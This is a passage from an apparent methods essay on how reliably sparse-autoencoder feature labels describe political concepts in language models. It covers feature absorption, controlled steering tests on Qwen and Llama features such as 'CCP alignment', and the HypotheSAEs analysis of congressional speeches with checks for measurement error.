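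Political features carry a further risk because the nesting protects a general feature only from specific features in later parts. Trump is so prominent in recent American text that his feature could easily be among the first 2,048, along with his party's, and the nesting would then not stop it from absorbing the party direction. Users of a Matryoshka SAE should still check how the party feature behaves on text about the party's most famous members.

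### Searching for the whole set

A search for a party should start from the concept and use labels only at the end. The following procedure combines steps from several of these papers, but nobody has tested the combination on political features.

The first step is to train a probe for the concept at the same layer as the SAE. For "Republican politicians", the positive texts mention Republicans and the negative ones mention Democrats, foreign politicians or nobody in politics. The probe should predict whom the text is about, not the author's party, which is what Tam's probe predicts. Trump should make up only a small share of the positive texts, or the probe may learn to detect Trump. A good test is whether it detects Republicans who were absent from its training texts.

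Next, the researcher lists the features that add to the probe's direction. For one feature on one text, the share is:

share = z × (d · w) / (x · w)

Here z is the feature's strength, d its direction, w the probe's direction and x the model's activity. The share depends on strength as well as overlap, which matters because feature 1085 would have ranked far below 6510 on overlap alone. Shares are unstable when x · w is close to zero, so the calculation should use only texts on which the probe is confident. The constant and the reconstruction error also account for part of x · w. If they account for most of it, no set of features will capture the concept.

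Comparing feature directions can then find related features that the texts missed. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also kept features that fired on every prompt in a set but not on a contrasting set. For a party, the set could be one sentence about each of twenty Republicans, with the same sentences about Democrats as the contrast. This test excludes a feature that misses even one of the twenty, so the researcher should also look at features that fire on most of them. No single cutoff for cosine similarity works everywhere. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma when matching features between dictionaries.

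The most informative step is to collect the texts where the probe is confident but the expected feature does not activate, and sort them by politician. If nearly all of these texts are about Trump, and one other feature contributes most of the component along the probe's direction in them, absorption is the likely cause. The encoder provides further evidence, because an absorbed feature's row points away from the specific concept. In the derivation, the general feature's row is g − δt, so its dot product with t is −δ. If the texts are all about governors, the expected feature is probably just narrow. If they follow no pattern, it may respond to phrasing or be unreliable.

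Finally, the researcher should label and score the features as a group. In the invented example, the label could be "Republican politicians: feature A for all except Trump, feature B for Trump". If feature B fires on 290 of the 300 mentions of Trump, the two features together cover 990 of the 1,000, and recall rises from 0.70 to 0.99. But feature B might also fire on 110 passages about Trump's hotels, which would make precision 990 / 1,100, or 0.90. Each added feature can bring in irrelevant text, so the researcher should stop adding features when recall no longer improves much.

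### What goes wrong when an audit uses one feature

An audit that counts only the feature with the matching label can report a change that never happened. Suppose an auditor compares two sets of model answers, each with 1,000 mentions of Republican politicians. Trump accounts for 100 mentions in the first set and 500 in the second. A "Republican politicians" feature that doesn't fire on Trump fires 900 times in the first set and 500 times in the second, so the auditor reports that the model now mentions Republicans much less often. Comparisons between parties can fail in the same way if one party has a single dominant figure and the other doesn't.

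Switching off a single feature is also misleading. If the auditor switches off "Republican politicians" and asks about Trump, nothing changes because the feature was already inactive, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the party makes no difference to how the model describes him. Switching off "Donald Trump" removes the party direction along with everything specific to the man, so the auditor may attribute the whole effect to the name.

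In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model reported by switching off the main feature for the true letter and switching on the main feature for another letter. With the best SAEs this often worked, but the average combined words for which it worked completely with words for which it had no effect. It also worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. An auditor who tested only three or four politicians could happen to pick those for whom the method works.

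An auditor can separate the effect of the party from that of the person with the method that Chanin and colleagues used on "short". The auditor switches off the Trump feature twice, first as it is and then after removing the part of its direction that lies along the party probe. If the answers change much less the second time, most of the effect came from the party.

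## Testing the label against what the model writes

A label usually describes the text that makes a feature fire. Switching the feature off, as in the Trump example, tests its effect on what the model writes, which can be quite different. An SAE learns the two separately, so *Steering LLMs?* treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. A feature that detects criticism of President Biden doesn't necessarily make the model criticise him. After reading an attack on a politician, a model might write a defence, a balanced summary or a refusal, and a feature that fires on the attack could contribute to any of them.

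After amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether the same method could reduce social bias. The results were mixed. According to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), steering could strengthen or weaken social and political biases, but *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that reducing the biases somewhat lowered performance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds that the method worked only within a limited range of strengths and had off-target effects, and that the text on which a feature fired was a poor guide to the effect of steering it.

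Durmus's *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024) includes a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". Adding it could make a model avoid stereotypes or bring gender into more of its answers, and either result would fit the label. Off-target effects are also easy to miss in a political audit. Someone who steers with an abortion feature and asks only about abortion won't notice if answers on immigration change too.

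### A steering test with controls

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity on every token:

x′ = x + α × m × d

Here x is the activity, d is the feature's direction, m is the largest strength the feature reached in the training text, and α is the steering strength the experimenter chooses. An α of 1 adds the feature at its natural maximum, and a negative α subtracts it. If m is 15 and α is 0.5, the experimenter adds 7.5 × d. Other papers use other scales, so their steering strengths aren't comparable. Arad and colleagues replace m with the strength of the most active feature on the prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add a vector of fixed length, such as 500 in a model whose activity averages about 1,577 in length.

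To test the label "support for stricter border controls", a researcher could collect 30 questions about immigration and 30 about unrelated subjects such as cooking, then generate answers at several steering strengths. Someone who doesn't know which answers come from the steered model then marks the ones that favour stricter controls. The researcher repeats the test with several random directions of the same length, because steering strongly enough in any direction changes what a model writes. The last column of this invented example shows coherence, measured as word variety (the number of different words divided by the total) relative to the unsteered answers.

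| Strength | Favour stricter controls, feature | Favour stricter controls, random directions | Unrelated answers that mention the border | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 21 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 26 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 12 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.34 |

At strength 1, the feature moves 12 answers toward stricter controls and the random directions move one, while the text stays normal. This is good evidence for a claim about stance. At strength 2, the effect is larger, but the model mentions the border in answers about cooking, so part of the change may be a change of topic. At strength 4, word variety has collapsed and many of the answers probably no longer argue for anything, so the drop doesn't mean that the feature turns the model against border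 controls.

Pushes along random directions need to be as large as the push along the feature, because random pushes also do some damage. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, large random pushes reduced the word variety of Qwen3-1.7B by about a third. The difference between feature and random directions was clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting a feature cut word variety on unrelated tasks to 27% of normal, while random directions of the same length cut it only to 90%.

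Measuring word variety also catches damage that simpler checks miss. Software that looks for very short answers and endlessly repeated words found nothing wrong with some steered text whose word variety was about a third of normal. This is a serious risk for political features, because a model that keeps repeating a slogan could look strongly partisan to a judge.

If the feature has no effect, the researcher should check whether the model can be steered on these questions. A suitable comparison would be a direction from *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Those directions came from statements already sorted into left and right, and they shifted models' political answers. The direction should come from a late enough layer. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction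 for authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Steering at an early layer could therefore move a model left on one question and right on another.

### Political features in Chinese and American models

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published a much more detailed steering test of political features in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They wanted to find features that one model has and another lacks, and they mainly compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

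Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but works on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and a single list of feature strengths has to reconstruct the activity of both, so each feature normally has two directions, one for each model. Ordinary crosscoders favour features that both models share, because those reduce the reconstruction error for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 percent of the dictionary's 131,072 features, about 6,550, for each model alone. A feature reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama and can't help reconstruct Llama's activity.

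Automatic labels then determined which features anyone looked at. A Claude model read the ten passages on which each feature fired most strongly and wrote a label. The appendix lists the model as Claude 4.1 Opus but gives the version string claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to the earlier Claude Opus 4. The same model scored the labels by detection, using ten of the strongest passages and ten random ones. On this test, 5,129 of Qwen's features and 4,133 of Llama's scored at least 0.8. This is the easy version of the test because it has no hard negatives.

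In the same prompt, Jiralerspong and Bricken also asked Claude to flag any feature related to harmful content, which reduced the lists to 251 features for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The prompt's examples of harmful content included bias, censorship and manipulation but not political slant, so a feature with a bland label such as "references to Taiwan" could easily have gone unflagged. The two researchers did have some idea of what to look for, since earlier work had found a DeepSeek model that refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

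### The two features on 30 prompts

The researchers named one of Qwen's features "CCP alignment" and tested it on 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs and press freedom. Qwen answered each question at 17 strengths of the feature, from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5, for a total of 510 answers. Claude rated each answer for coherence and for agreement with the Chinese government. The agreement scale ran from 1 to 5, where 1 meant open discussion, 3 a smooth refusal and 5 obvious propaganda.

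Adding the feature raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, and the text stayed coherent. Unsteered Qwen declined to answer a question about 4 June 1989. When steered at −1.5, the model described the protests, the army's use of force and civilian casualties. At 2, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability and national unity.

The test of Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature used 30 questions about the United States and steering strengths from −10 to 10. Adding the feature made Llama's answers steadily more boastful about the country, while subtracting it had no clear effect. In one of the most convincing examples, Llama was asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, with no mention of the United States. Without steering, it listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. At a strength of only 0.5, it named the United States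 as the leader in one field after another, including military power, innovation and human rights.

Steering the other model had almost no effect in either test. In a separate check, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a trained linear map to translate each direction into the other model, but the translated directions didn't produce the same behaviour. A poor translation could also explain this result, so the evidence that the other model lacks the feature is weaker than the evidence that the feature works in its own model.

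They also asked about other countries, to see whether the features stood for propaganda or national pride in general. With the CCP feature added, Qwen brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies elsewhere. With the American feature added, Llama described the United States when asked to describe China, India or Italy. Neither result fits a label of general propaganda or national pride. But the printed American examples use strengths of 4, 10 and 5, far above the feature's natural maximum, and the answer about Italy soon starts repeating phrases about the world's most powerful military. Those answers are better evidence that the feature represents the United States as a topic than that it represents a belief in American superiority.

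The checks didn't include pushes in random directions. This matters most for the Tiananmen result, because a random push might also disrupt a refusal. It seems much less likely that one would make Qwen defend the Chinese government.

A Claude model wrote the labels, flagged the features and judged the steered answers, so any slant it has could affect all three steps. The researchers checked 25 of its ratings against their own, but those came from the test of whether features transfer between models, not from the political ratings. The examples are clear enough that I doubt a different judge would reverse the main finding, though it might change the size of the effect.

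### Where the labels and the effects disagreed

The researchers chose the names "CCP alignment" and "American exceptionalism" themselves. A reader who saw only the automatic labels for the same features would have expected something else.

| Researchers' name | Automatic label, shortened | Effect of adding the feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | "Chinese human rights issues, political dissent, and persecution of activists and religious groups" | Defends the Chinese government | 5 of 5 |
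| Debt trap (Qwen) | China's foreign lending, particularly concerns about "debt trap diplomacy" | Praises China's Belt and Road investment programme | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | Hong Kong's political status, freedoms and governance | Declares loyalty to Beijing's principles for Hong Kong | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | Taiwan's political relations with China, including sovereignty | Claims to represent China's only legitimate government | 2 of 5 |
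| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Claims that compare or describe nations, particularly the United States | Asserts American superiority | 4 of 5 |

The first label is accurate about the subject but misleading about the effect. Critics of the Chinese government use the words "human rights" and "persecution", so someone who relied on the label would probably expect the feature to make Qwen more critical, but it does the opposite. Critics also use the phrase "debt trap diplomacy", yet adding that feature led Qwen to praise Chinese lending. Both labels could be correct if Qwen learned to answer discussion of these subjects with the government's position, since each feature would then fire on the criticism and help produce the reply.

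The evidence for the three narrower Chinese features is weaker. The printed examples all come from one question, "What's on your mind?", at strengths of 1.5 to 3, and subtracting the features had no interpretable effect. The Taiwan example also appears under a second, non-political label about Taiwanese places, companies and culture.

The narrower features also recurred less often. Three of the five runs reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for each model and used different random starting numbers, while the other two reserved 3 percent and 1 percent. Those two runs found neither the Hong Kong feature nor the Taiwan feature. The "CCP alignment" feature appears in all five runs only if labels are matched loosely. In one run the corresponding label concerns authoritarian governments in general, and in another it covers the communist governments of both China and North Korea. Anthropic's *A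 “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, adds that the method can't show whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or from the training data.

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, produced a simpler mismatch between a label and the model's output. One GPT-OSS feature was labelled as references to OpenAI as a company or non-profit research organisation. Adding the feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT, even when it was answering everyday questions, such as ones about exercise and photosynthesis, that gave it no reason to mention OpenAI or ChatGPT. The label had the right subject but left out the feature's effect on how the model describes itself.

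Other features had clear labels but no consistent effect when used for steering. One of Qwen's fired on text about the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and another on the origins of COVID-19. The closest thing to an American partisan feature in the study was one in Llama that fired on rhetoric casting the media, Democrats and technology companies as enemies of conservative values. Steering with it had no clear effect either. The instruction-trained Llama also stayed balanced when Tam steered it with partisan features, so alignment training may make such effects harder to produce. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect instead that these features represent details of broader ones and have little influence alone, though both explanations could be true.

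### When a different strength brings out different behaviour

Most steering experiments check a label at only one strength, which can make the label look more complete than it is. In May 2026, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reported two features that produced the labelled behaviour at some strengths and a different behaviour at others. Both labels described a non-political behaviour, the tendency of small chat models to respond to personal questions with a disclaimer that they are only an AI.

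The clearer case was in Gemma-2-2B. Without steering, 97 percent of its answers to three open-ended questions contained a disclaimer. At a steering strength of −200, the share fell to 61 percent, as expected from the label. The text was as varied as normal, but every answer now used a collective "we", up from 6 percent without steering, and nothing in the label suggested this change.

The other case, in Qwen3-1.7B, is less convincing. Its disclaimers became rarer at high strengths in both directions:

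| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At strength 500, the model replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding it shouldn't have removed them. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were fully coherent, with no repeated phrases and normal word variety.

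Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such switches are. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where a switch would show up. Tests of a political label should therefore include reading the answers at each strength, not just counting the expected behaviour. A feature labelled "opposition to immigration" might produce arguments about border security at one strength and about wages at another, and a judge who counts only opposition to immigration would miss the change.

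A feature that has no effect when subtracted alone may still matter in combination with others. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three at once sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes of about the same size. The other features may have compensated when only one was missing. Similarly, the Falun Gong feature might matter only in combination with Qwen's other features for sensitive subjects. A researcher could test this by subtracting several of them together. The comparison with a single feature would need to use the same total push, because on Llama part of the apparent advantage of combining features disappeared once the single-feature push was equally large.

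### Labels that start from the output

An explainer could label a feature by its effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who described features this way and found that descriptions based on activating text fail to capture that effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues favour using both kinds of evidence, including the tokens that a feature promotes. The explainer could also read steered text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had the Qwen disclaimer feature labelled again from steered answers, without revealing the first label, the new labels described philosophical contemplation applied to any topic.

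Arad and colleagues measured how often a feature's input and output match. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they add the feature with a large strength after the neutral words "In my experience," and see how much more likely the promoted tokens become:

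P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with the feature added − P without it

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. One feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Adding a small amount of it had no effect, and adding a large amount made the model repeat "school". Another feature, which promotes "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Adding it produced fluent sentences about hair.

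Across 6,800 features in two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both. This pattern is often a reason to doubt labels, but the input score measures only whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. For example, the GPT-2 feature labelled "the two major parties in the US" promotes "senators" and "lawmakers". If it fires on "Republican" and "Democratic", its input score could be zero even though the label is accurate.

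The few features that scored high on both were also awkward to steer with, because they tended to produce words that usually accompany the word they fire on. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses. Similarly, a feature for the word "left" might make a model write "wing" without making the model more left-wing.

The low scores in the middle layers shouldn't rule out political features either. Tam's SAE and the crosscoders all use activations from layers near the middle, where the "CCP alignment" feature had a strong effect on whole answers. A political position can be expressed in many different words, so a score based only on a feature's top tokens may miss it.

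Choosing features by output score seems to improve steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. That gain is relative to the SAE scores that AxBench's creators published. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, selecting features raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other. Giving the model a written instruction instead scored about 1.07.

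Later work has also found better ways to choose features for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got better steering in all three models it tested by selecting features according to how much they change the model's confidence in the next token. *From Input to Output* (2026) labels both what triggers a feature and what the feature does, then has a language model use those labels to pick features. On 500 pairs of concepts and features in Gemma-2-2B, its overall result was 30.5 percent better than selection by output score and 23.2 percent better than no selection, which implies that selection by output score did slightly worse than no selection on this test. None of this work focused on political features, but it suggests that a good label for a feature's effect needs more than a list of the tokens it promotes.

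### Whether a label has to describe effects

A reasonable defence of ordinary labels is that they describe only what a feature detects, not its effect on what the model writes. On this view, the Falun Gong label isn't wrong just because the feature doesn't steer the model. A researcher who wants to find passages about Falun Gong needs only a feature that fires on them, and hard negatives test that better than steering does.

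I think this defence is right for anyone who uses features only to read text. It doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know what the model will write. An auditor who sees the "human rights issues" feature fire on a question about Tiananmen Square could wrongly conclude that Qwen is inclined to discuss the subject openly, even if the label has a good detection score. Arad and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that how well a label describes a feature's activations has, on average, a weak negative correlation with the feature's causal role.

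Steering shows what a direction can do when someone adds it, which may differ from what the feature does in ordinary use. Steering the CCP feature at −1.5 subtracts one and a half times the largest strength it reached in the training text, which goes well beyond switching it off. A closer test of its normal role would subtract exactly the strength it has on each token of the Tiananmen question. If Qwen then answered the question, the feature would be part of why Qwen normally refuses.

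An accurate label for an audit should therefore describe separately what the feature detects and what it does when steered, and name the model and the steering strengths. For Qwen's feature, the label might read "fires on Chinese dissent and human rights; makes Qwen3-8B defend the Chinese government when added at strengths of 1 to 2". For the Falun Gong feature, the second half would be "no consistent effect when steered alone". If nobody has tested a feature's effect, the second half should be "effect unknown".

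## Using labels to measure political text

Researchers who study speeches rather than models can find the features that predict a speaker's party and treat the features' labels as findings, such as "Republicans talk more about illegal immigration". They may then have a language model code new speeches using only the labels, which is convenient because a label can be applied to any text. But a feature may activate on different speeches from the ones its label describes, so using the label instead can change the finding.

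### From speeches to tested labels

The main example is HypotheSAEs, the method in Movva, Peng and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They applied it to speeches from the US Congress that sat from January 2005 to January 2007. They split long speeches into ten-sentence excerpts and used about 114,000 for training, 16,000 for tuning and 12,000 for the final test. They kept all the excerpts from each speech in the same group.

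An OpenAI embedding model turns each excerpt into one list of 1,536 numbers, and the SAE rewrites that list using 32 of its 4,096 features. A feature therefore fires on an excerpt as a whole, not on particular tokens. A regression then predicts party from the feature strengths by minimizing:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term pushes most weights to zero. Movva and colleagues adjusted λ until exactly 20 features kept a weight.

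For each of the 20 features, GPT-4o compared ten excerpts from the top tenth of the feature's non-zero strengths with ten from the bottom tenth and wrote three candidate labels. GPT-4o-mini then applied each candidate to 100 strong and 100 weak excerpts, and the candidate with the highest F1 score became the label.

This filter can matter a lot. In a test on restaurant reviews, one feature's best label, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while its worst, about the restaurant's attempts to deal with a complaint, explained 0.3 percent. But on the speeches, writing a single label and skipping the filter worked almost as well.

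Finally, GPT-4o-mini coded the 12,000 test excerpts using the 20 labels, and a second regression predicted party from those codes, without using the feature strengths. A label passed if its p-value was below 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 threshold divided by the number of labels.

### What the labels found in Congress

Fifteen of the 20 labels passed, and all 20 together predicted party with an AUC of 0.70. The table lists some of the labels that passed. Each label's score is the Republican share of the excerpts that fit the label, minus the Republican share of the rest.

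| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" | 0.30 |
| Mentions hearings by Senate committees | 0.18 |
| Mentions the scheduling of Senate votes | 0.17 |
| Discusses illegal immigration | 0.15 |
| Discusses economic growth | 0.01 |
| Mentions the national debt or raising the debt limit | −0.40 |
| Criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy | −0.44 |
| Criticizes the administration's handling of the Iraq war | −0.45 |

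Some of these findings are not about what the parties believe. The three labels with the highest Republican scores concern procedure, probably because Republicans controlled both chambers and their leaders ran the schedule. The parties differ by only one percentage point on "discusses economic growth", but the label passed because the regression holds the other 19 labels constant. "Republicans talk more about economic growth" would be a poor summary of that result.

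Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam labels the units of a small network trained to predict party, and HypoGeniC uses a language model to generate hypotheses from examples. The costs are at January 2025 prices.

| Method | Labels that passed, of 20 | AUC | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.70 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
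| BERTopic | 10 | 0.64 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| NLParam | 8 | 0.65 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 5 | 0.68 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs' clearest advantage is its number of distinct findings, since HypoGeniC predicted party nearly as well. The comparison is also slightly uneven because, to limit costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC trained on at most 20,000 excerpts, and HypoGeniC wrote its hypotheses with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Still, the SAE itself seems to help. Across three datasets, 45 labels passed with the SAE, compared with 30 when Movva and colleagues labelled the numbers in the embeddings directly.

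They also compared their labels with 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as typical of one party. Counts of those phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant labels from a larger run raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still predicted party when the regression included the phrases. The labels can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study lists "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while the matching label adds that the speaker criticizes them.

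Three computational social scientists who weren't authors rated the significant labels for the speeches and for a set of news headlines. By majority vote, they found 24 of the 30 labels helpful and 29 clear. This is good evidence that researchers can use the labels, but the raters weren't asked whether GPT-4o-mini had applied them correctly.

### How the result can change when the label does the coding

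A label may fit only a feature's strongest examples, as with Tam's feature 12677, and this distorts any count based on the feature. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to be about international conflict in general. Counting how often it fires would overstate how much the texts discuss nuclear weapons.

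The effect on a partisan finding can be larger. In an invented example with 5,000 speeches from each party, a feature fires mostly on speeches about border enforcement, but its label, "discusses immigration", also fits speeches about refugees and work visas.

| | Republican | Democratic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires, label fits | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Feature fires, label doesn't fit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
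| Feature silent, label fits | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Neither | 4,640 | 4,660 | 9,300 |

The feature fires on 400 speeches, of which 280 (70 percent) are Republican, compared with 49 percent of the speeches where it does not fire, so its score is 0.21. The label fits 600 speeches, of which 280 (47 percent) are Republican, compared with 50 percent of the rest, so its score is −0.04. A researcher who codes by the feature therefore finds that Republicans talk more about immigration, while one who codes by the label finds that Democrats do, by a small margin. If the 300 speeches that only the label covers had split evenly between the parties, the label's score would have been 0.09, which is smaller than the feature's but in the same direction.

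Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two scores can be:

gap ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of text where the label doesn't fit and where the feature is silent)

In the example, half of the speeches that fit the label activate the feature, so precision is 0.50. Recall is 300/400, or 0.75. The limit is therefore 0.50/0.94 = 0.53, and the actual gap is 0.24. To guarantee that a score of 0.21 keeps its sign, precision and recall would both have to be above about 0.80.

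The labels in HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.84 across the three datasets, but that figure covers only excerpts on which the feature activates strongly or weakly. It leaves out excerpts on which the feature doesn't activate, the kind that reversed the result in the invented example. More reassuringly, replacing the 20 features with their labels did not reduce accuracy in predicting party from the congressional speeches. The labels worked well as a group, although individual labels could still have been more or less predictive than the features they replaced.

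HypotheSAEs avoids the worst of this problem by reporting scores based on the labels. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) instead measures with the feature and uses the label only to describe the result. One of its examples reanalyses an experiment in which participants explained why another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The share of answers that activated a feature labelled "references to the Washington Post as a cited source" was 14.8 percentage points higher when participants had been told that the person read a supporting article first. If the label is inaccurate, this increase may not mean that more participants cited the newspaper.

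### Checks for a measurement

The most basic check is to test on held-out data, but the result depends on how the researcher divides the data. Movva and colleagues kept each speech together but don't describe doing the same for each speaker. One of the features that Peng and colleagues list from these speeches is "North Dakota or its communities". All three of the state's members of Congress were Democrats at the time, so the feature could predict party in both the training and test data even if it reflected nothing about Democrats in general. Keeping all of a state's members in either the training or the test data would expose this problem.

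A related check is to compare the parties within groups of similar speeches. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) adapted HypotheSAEs to do this in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Before selecting features, they subtract each group's average from the feature strengths and the party variable, and give rare groups more weight. In artificial data where the relevant groups were rare, this raised the match with the true differences from an F1 of 0.23 to 0.53. On the same congressional speeches, they separated policy from procedure. The new method found labels about border security and the economy that the standard one had missed, but procedure still featured strongly in both lists. Two scholars rated the new labels somewhat more helpful, though there were only two to rate.

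Subtracting averages doesn't help if an association changes direction between groups. For example, Democrats may have mentioned the national debt more in 2005–07 because a Republican was president, and the pattern could reverse under a Democrat. For such cases, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different effect in each group, which raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.58 in another artificial test.

The researcher also has to correct for the number of features tried. In Carlson's example, 100 of 10,000 features really differ between two groups. Even if testing each feature at the 5 percent level found all 100, it would also pick out about 495 that differ only by chance, so 83 percent of the discoveries would be false. In the police experiment, Carlson tested 4,697 features on 879 answers. Five passed a correction that allows a 5 percent chance of any false discovery, and 15 passed a looser one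 that allows a 5 percent chance of five or more. Movva and colleagues needed to correct for only 20 tests because they chose their features on separate data. Someone who chooses and tests features on the same speeches has to correct for all 4,096.

Next, people should code a sample by hand. They should see the text and the label but not the party, the language model's answer or whether the feature fired. The sample should include 50 speeches from each row of the table, with the results weighted to represent the whole corpus. A simple random sample of 200 speeches from the invented example would include only about six where the label fits but the feature does not fire. The researcher can then report how well the coders agree with one another, with the language model and with the feature. For disputed topics, the coders should come from both parties.

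Researchers should report agreement separately for each party, because uneven error rates can create a false difference between parties. Suppose each party gives 300 speeches about immigration, and the language model recognises 95 percent of the Republican ones but only 75 percent of the Democratic ones. It will count 285 Republican speeches and 225 Democratic ones, so Republicans will seem to talk about immigration more. The coding instructions also affect the counts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the prompt defines a feature as present if the text is merely "related to the feature's concept". Under that rule, a speech about farm wages might count as one about illegal immigration.

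Plain accuracy is a poor measure of agreement for rare topics. Carlson treats a label as well interpreted if it correctly predicts whether the feature fires for more than 75 percent of held-out texts. If a feature fires on 5 percent of those texts, a label that fits none of the texts would still score 95 percent. Precision and recall, which Carlson also defines, would reveal the failure.

Finally, the researcher should compare the labels with simpler methods. A word count shows whether the labels add anything, and a plain probe on the embeddings shows how much they miss. On the congressional speeches, the full set of 4,096 features predicted party as well as the embeddings did. Accuracy fell only when Movva and colleagues cut the set to 20, so the short list leaves out some of what separates the parties. A researcher who already knows which topic to count may not need an SAE, since simpler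 methods have done better at detecting known concepts.

### Whether a label is only a hypothesis

Peng and colleagues have a good reply to worries about unfaithful labels. They argue that a label only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test without the feature by coding the text directly. If the feature was unreliable, the hypothesis will fail and nobody will be misled. Five of the 20 congressional labels failed this test, so it does screen out some labels.

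The argument works when the claim is about text, the coding is accurate, and the test data are new and cover the same range as the claim. Held-out speeches from 2005–07 can support a claim about that Congress, but showing that Democrats generally talk more about the debt would require speeches from other periods.

Testing also can't recover findings that a bad label hides. The feature for billing disputes helped predict restaurant ratings, but a hypothesis based on its worst label would have failed the test, and a researcher would probably have discarded it. A bad label could hide a real political difference in the same way.

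The argument fails for claims about the model, because a label can pass the test and still misdescribe its feature. If someone labelled Tam's feature 32143 "border security", coding new tweets by that label might well confirm that Republicans talk more about border security. That finding would be true of the tweets, but the label would still be wrong because the feature responds to a format.

Tam notes that a feature can predict party well without pointing along the model's partisan direction. HypotheSAEs provides even less support for claims about a chatbot, because its features come from an embedding model, which doesn't write text.
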